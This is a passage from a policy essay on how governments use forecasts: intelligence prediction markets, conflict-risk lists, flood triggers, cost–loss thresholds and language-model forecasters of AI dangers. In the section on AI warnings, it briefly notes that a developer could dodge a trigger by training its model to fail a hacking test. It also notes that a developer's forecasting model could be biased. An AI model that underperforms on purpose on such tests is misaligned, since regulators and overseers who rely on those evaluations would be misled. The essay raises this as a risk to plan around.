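| no career incentive to use the forecasts, and no office responsible for them | 60% |
| decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| forecasts too hard or slow to use | 8% |
| methods too opaque | 8% |

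The market's history supports the first explanation. The National Intelligence Council agreed to run the market but then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency decided running a finished system was not its job, and the funding ended in 2020.

The 8% figure may understate how much opacity matters. These figures come from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which naturally led people to talk about budgets and offices. When asked what information should accompany a forecast, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked. The interviewees also had prior links to forecasting projects or the researchers, so they were probably more sympathetic to forecasting than most officials.

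Some of the indifference was defensible. One interviewee argued that major decisions rarely depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Under the cost–loss rule, this holds for an official whose threshold for acting is 5%, who would act at either probability, but not for one whose threshold is 30%, who would act only at 40%. Forecasters who don't know what an official is deciding can't tell which case applies.

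The forecasters' advantage was also smaller than often claimed. Many people, including Spokojny in *Forecasting in Policymaking* (2022), have repeated that trained amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traced the claim to an unpublished study that had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. With the same method for both groups, the gap was about 10% and not statistically significant. This comparison differs from the one between the market and written reports, but an official who had heard the 30% figure would have had good reason to be sceptical.

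During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government had senior people interested in forecasting, but it wanted explanations of what was going on more. The Institute for Progress quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalled that Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had found such explanations more useful than forecasts. Officials needed to know how the virus would spread and what could stop it. Officials can use a probability to decide whether to worry, but they also need to know which precautions would reduce the loss.

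### Lists of countries at risk

Conflict forecasters have given governments early warnings for decades. In 1994 the CIA set up the Political Instability Task Force, whose statistical model ranked countries by their risk of civil war, coups and similar crises. According to *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the foreign-policy reform group fp21, 86% of the crises between 1995 and 2004 began in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. The figure was only 35% when researchers applied the same model to the following decade, by which time the causes of instability had changed.

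Even at its best, a list of the countries most at risk of collapse consists mostly of false alarms. Suppose three of 160 countries collapse in a year. A list of the riskiest fifth would contain 32 countries. If it included 86% of those that collapse, it would have two or three correct warnings and about 29 false alarms.

A forecasting system can also be highly accurate without giving useful warning. A US Defense Department system was right more than 90% of the time about several kinds of instability, but so was the assumption that nothing would change from the previous year. The system improved on that assumption by predicting 56% of the changes, all of which the assumption misses.

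The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, estimates each country's risk of a new mass killing. fp21 reports that its average forecast has been about 8% for countries where a mass killing followed and 3% for the rest. Those figures could justify small steps, such as sending a diplomat to investigate, but perhaps not large ones, such as deploying troops. The project urges policymakers to pay close attention to the countries at highest risk, but no one is obliged to respond to its ranking in a particular way. That may explain some of the difference from Bangladesh, although sending troops abroad is also far more controversial than paying flood victims.

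Traditional intelligence sometimes does better than crowd forecasts. The Institute for Progress notes that US agencies called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Forecasters on Metaculus did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. The agencies presumably had secret information, so an official would have been right to give their warning more weight than a public forecast.

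### What is different about warnings on AI

A language-model forecaster might give a 5% chance that, within two years, criminals will use AI to disable a country's hospital computers for a week. None of the successful examples fits this warning well.

The first problem is that nobody has a long series of AI disasters against which to check a language model's warnings. Hurricane forecasters can check a model against many storms, and the designers of the Bangladesh triggers had more than 30 years of river data. Language models' good records on elections and petrol prices are only indirect evidence that they can forecast AI disasters, and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. A record built on past AI systems could also go out of date at least as quickly as the CIA's model did.

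It would help to forecast something measurable that comes before the harm. The Bangladesh triggers used the flow and level of the river, not the number of people who would go hungry. A government could ask whether an AI system will pass a specific hacking test within six months. Such forecasts can be checked often enough to build a record of their accuracy. Like river levels, which don't show which villages will flood, they leave some uncertainty about the harm itself, because they don't show how often passing the test leads to a real attack.

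The second problem is that officials have not agreed what to do. A flood forecast led to payments because the agencies had a list of recipients and money set aside. The response to a warning about AI could be anything from extra backups to a ban on releasing a model, and people disagree about the costs and benefits. Without a proposed action, there is no *C* or *L*, so even an official who accepts the 5% cannot say whether it is high enough to justify acting.

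Companies that build AI systems also have a stake in forecasts about AI, since a low forecast of danger may help them avoid regulation and a high forecast of AI's abilities may attract investors. In its essay on AI superforecasters, Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that a developer's model could be biased, or that a government could force a bias on it, but gives no example of a biased forecast. One way to check for bias would be to ask several developers' models the same questions, changing only which company each question is about. Buying forecasts from an independent company may not remove the problem, because such companies usually build their systems on the large developers' models.

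Developers can influence the outcome as well as the forecast. Nobody could lower the Jamuna River to avoid setting off a trigger, but a company may be able to avoid one by training its model to fail a test or by delaying a release until a deadline has passed.

Finally, different systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and each of three systems raises an alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% when it is not. If their errors are independent, three alarms raise the chance to 39%. If the systems always make the same errors, three alarms raise it only to 4%, the same as one alarm would. Both figures exceed a 2% threshold, but a ministry considering a costly precaution would need to know which was closer to the truth. Models trained on similar text and given the same news are likely to fall somewhere in between.

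### Do governments use AI forecasts yet?

The Hurricane Center shows that a government agency can rely on AI forecasts every day. It is much less clear how much governments use language-model forecasters. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 US federal agencies reported for 2025, up 69% in a year. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet begun operating. Agencies report only the uses they can disclose, so intelligence agencies could be using language-model forecasts without the public knowing.

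Brookings describes a risk-averse culture in which even talented technologists may choose conventional methods unless their superiors support experiments. This matches what Samotin's interviewees said about the intelligence market, and it suggests that replacing a crowd with an AI system would not remove the main obstacle.

Researchers and officials discussed the problem at a conference in June 2026. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, argued that prominent experts have little reason to give numerical forecasts because they can at best tie with other forecasters and they lose status if they are wrong. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute urged researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

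Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what follows. She also argued that officials should measure success by the harm they avoid, since 4,000 deaths are a terrible outcome but far better than 100,000. That standard fits the cost–loss rule well, but it is hard to apply in public because nobody sees the deaths that a precaution prevented.

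### Would officials listen to a machine?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives several reasons why governments might act on language-model warnings. An AI forecaster is cheap and answers within minutes, so an official can ask about the exact decision at hand. It is also a standard product with a name, which makes its reputation easier to explain than that of an unknown team of superforecasters. People may also suspect less political bias in a machine than in a human. He thinks people may gradually come to rely on AI systems' judgment if the systems make some very good predictions over the next several years.

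Alexander's reasons for pessimism are at least as strong. Governments already pursue policies that hardly any expert supports, so one more expert opinion may change little. He also sees well-informed people repeat false claims they could check with an AI system in a moment. In a later essay, from November 2026, he writes that politicians are hard to convince, but that people in AI safety take forecasts seriously and could use them when making grants or proposing policy.

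His own behaviour shows how hard it is to accept an unwelcome forecast. He asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had just put much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

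His excuse has some merit, because a treaty of this kind has no close precedent. He also mentions that AI experts have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. But a treaty depends on politics, and people who forecast AI capabilities well have a much weaker record of forecasting politics.

He could also have accepted the forecast and continued the campaign. If a treaty would be worth thousands of times what the campaign costs, even a small increase in its chance could justify the effort. The decision depends on how much the campaign raises that chance, for example from 0.5% to 1%, and neither forecast measured that. An official can likewise accept the probability in a warning but dispute the response it seems to imply.

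### Proposals for getting warnings used

The simplest proposal is to publish good forecasts and let officials consult them. Spokojny calls this the "analytical model" and doubts it would work, because officials could pick the forecasts that suit them. The intelligence market supports his doubts. AI makes this approach cheaper, but Samotin's interviewees did not describe cost as one of the main obstacles.

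Many of those interviewees thought officials would use such forecasts if a senior "champion" backed them. If the president's daily briefing included the forecasts, analysts would have a reason to supply them. Several federal technologists told Brookings that a supportive supervisor had helped their AI projects grow, which gives the idea some independent support. But a champion can leave or lose an election, and these are opinions about what would work rather than results from agencies that tried it.

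A more lasting approach is to require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of the interviewees supported this, while others feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. The same requirement could easily be applied to AI forecasts, and analysts would still be free to disagree. If analysts wrote down their own probabilities as well as their reasons, it would also create a record of whether they or the forecasts were more accurate. The Institute for Progress recommends stating numerical confidence levels in memos and polling colleagues anonymously, both of which would help build that record with little extra work.

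Officials could also help choose the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo on forecasting for US intelligence, proposes that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions. This addresses the complaint that forecasts are interesting but irrelevant, and Karger gives similar advice. However, officials might avoid questions with embarrassing answers, so someone outside the department should be able to add them.

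Spokojny's more ambitious proposal is for forecasters to estimate how well each policy option would work. Officials most want to know this, but current AI systems appear to be weaker at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. He also describes a system that breaks every policy into a chain of forecasts. His example, sending weapons to Ukraine, has six steps, from delivery to winning the war. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole plan would have only a 26% chance. Calculating these odds could expose wishful thinking, but Spokojny considers the full system impractical for now.

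Astral Codex Ten suggests dealing with biased or conflicting AI forecasts by letting many AI systems bet against one another, then trusting the forecasts of those that win money. This could work for the kinds of questions that resolve often. For a disaster that may never happen, years could pass before a bad forecaster lost its money. Betting also would not correct an error that all the systems shared.

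How a warning describes the danger may matter too. fp21 cites an experiment in which decision-makers were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when an analysis emphasised worst cases instead of the most likely ones. A warning about a 5% risk could therefore describe the disaster itself. But vivid descriptions could also make people overreact to poor forecasts, so the warning should also give the probability.

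Pre-agreed triggers have the best evidence of speeding up a response. Triggers for AI warnings should probably set off cheap steps first, as the Bangladesh plan did. The table gives an invented example for the attack on hospital computers, where each step adds to the ones above it.

| Additional step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| test whether hospitals can restore their data | $0.2 million | $20 million | 1% |
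| buy and prepare backup systems | $1.6 million | $40 million | 4% |
| disconnect vulnerable systems | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |

A forecast of a 5% chance of an attack would justify the first two steps but not the third. The ministry could think an attack unlikely and still agree that tests and backups were worth buying. Both would also help with ordinary equipment failures, so less of the money would be wasted if no attack came.

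Triggers need not conflict with Kayyem's demand for human responsibility, because people choose the thresholds and approve the plan. For drastic steps, the trigger could require a minister to decide by a deadline instead of starting the step automatically. Setting the thresholds is harder for AI, because there are no past disasters to test them on. A ministry could start with the step that would do the least harm if the forecast were wrong, then raise or lower the threshold as it learned how often the forecaster was right about the earlier warning signs.
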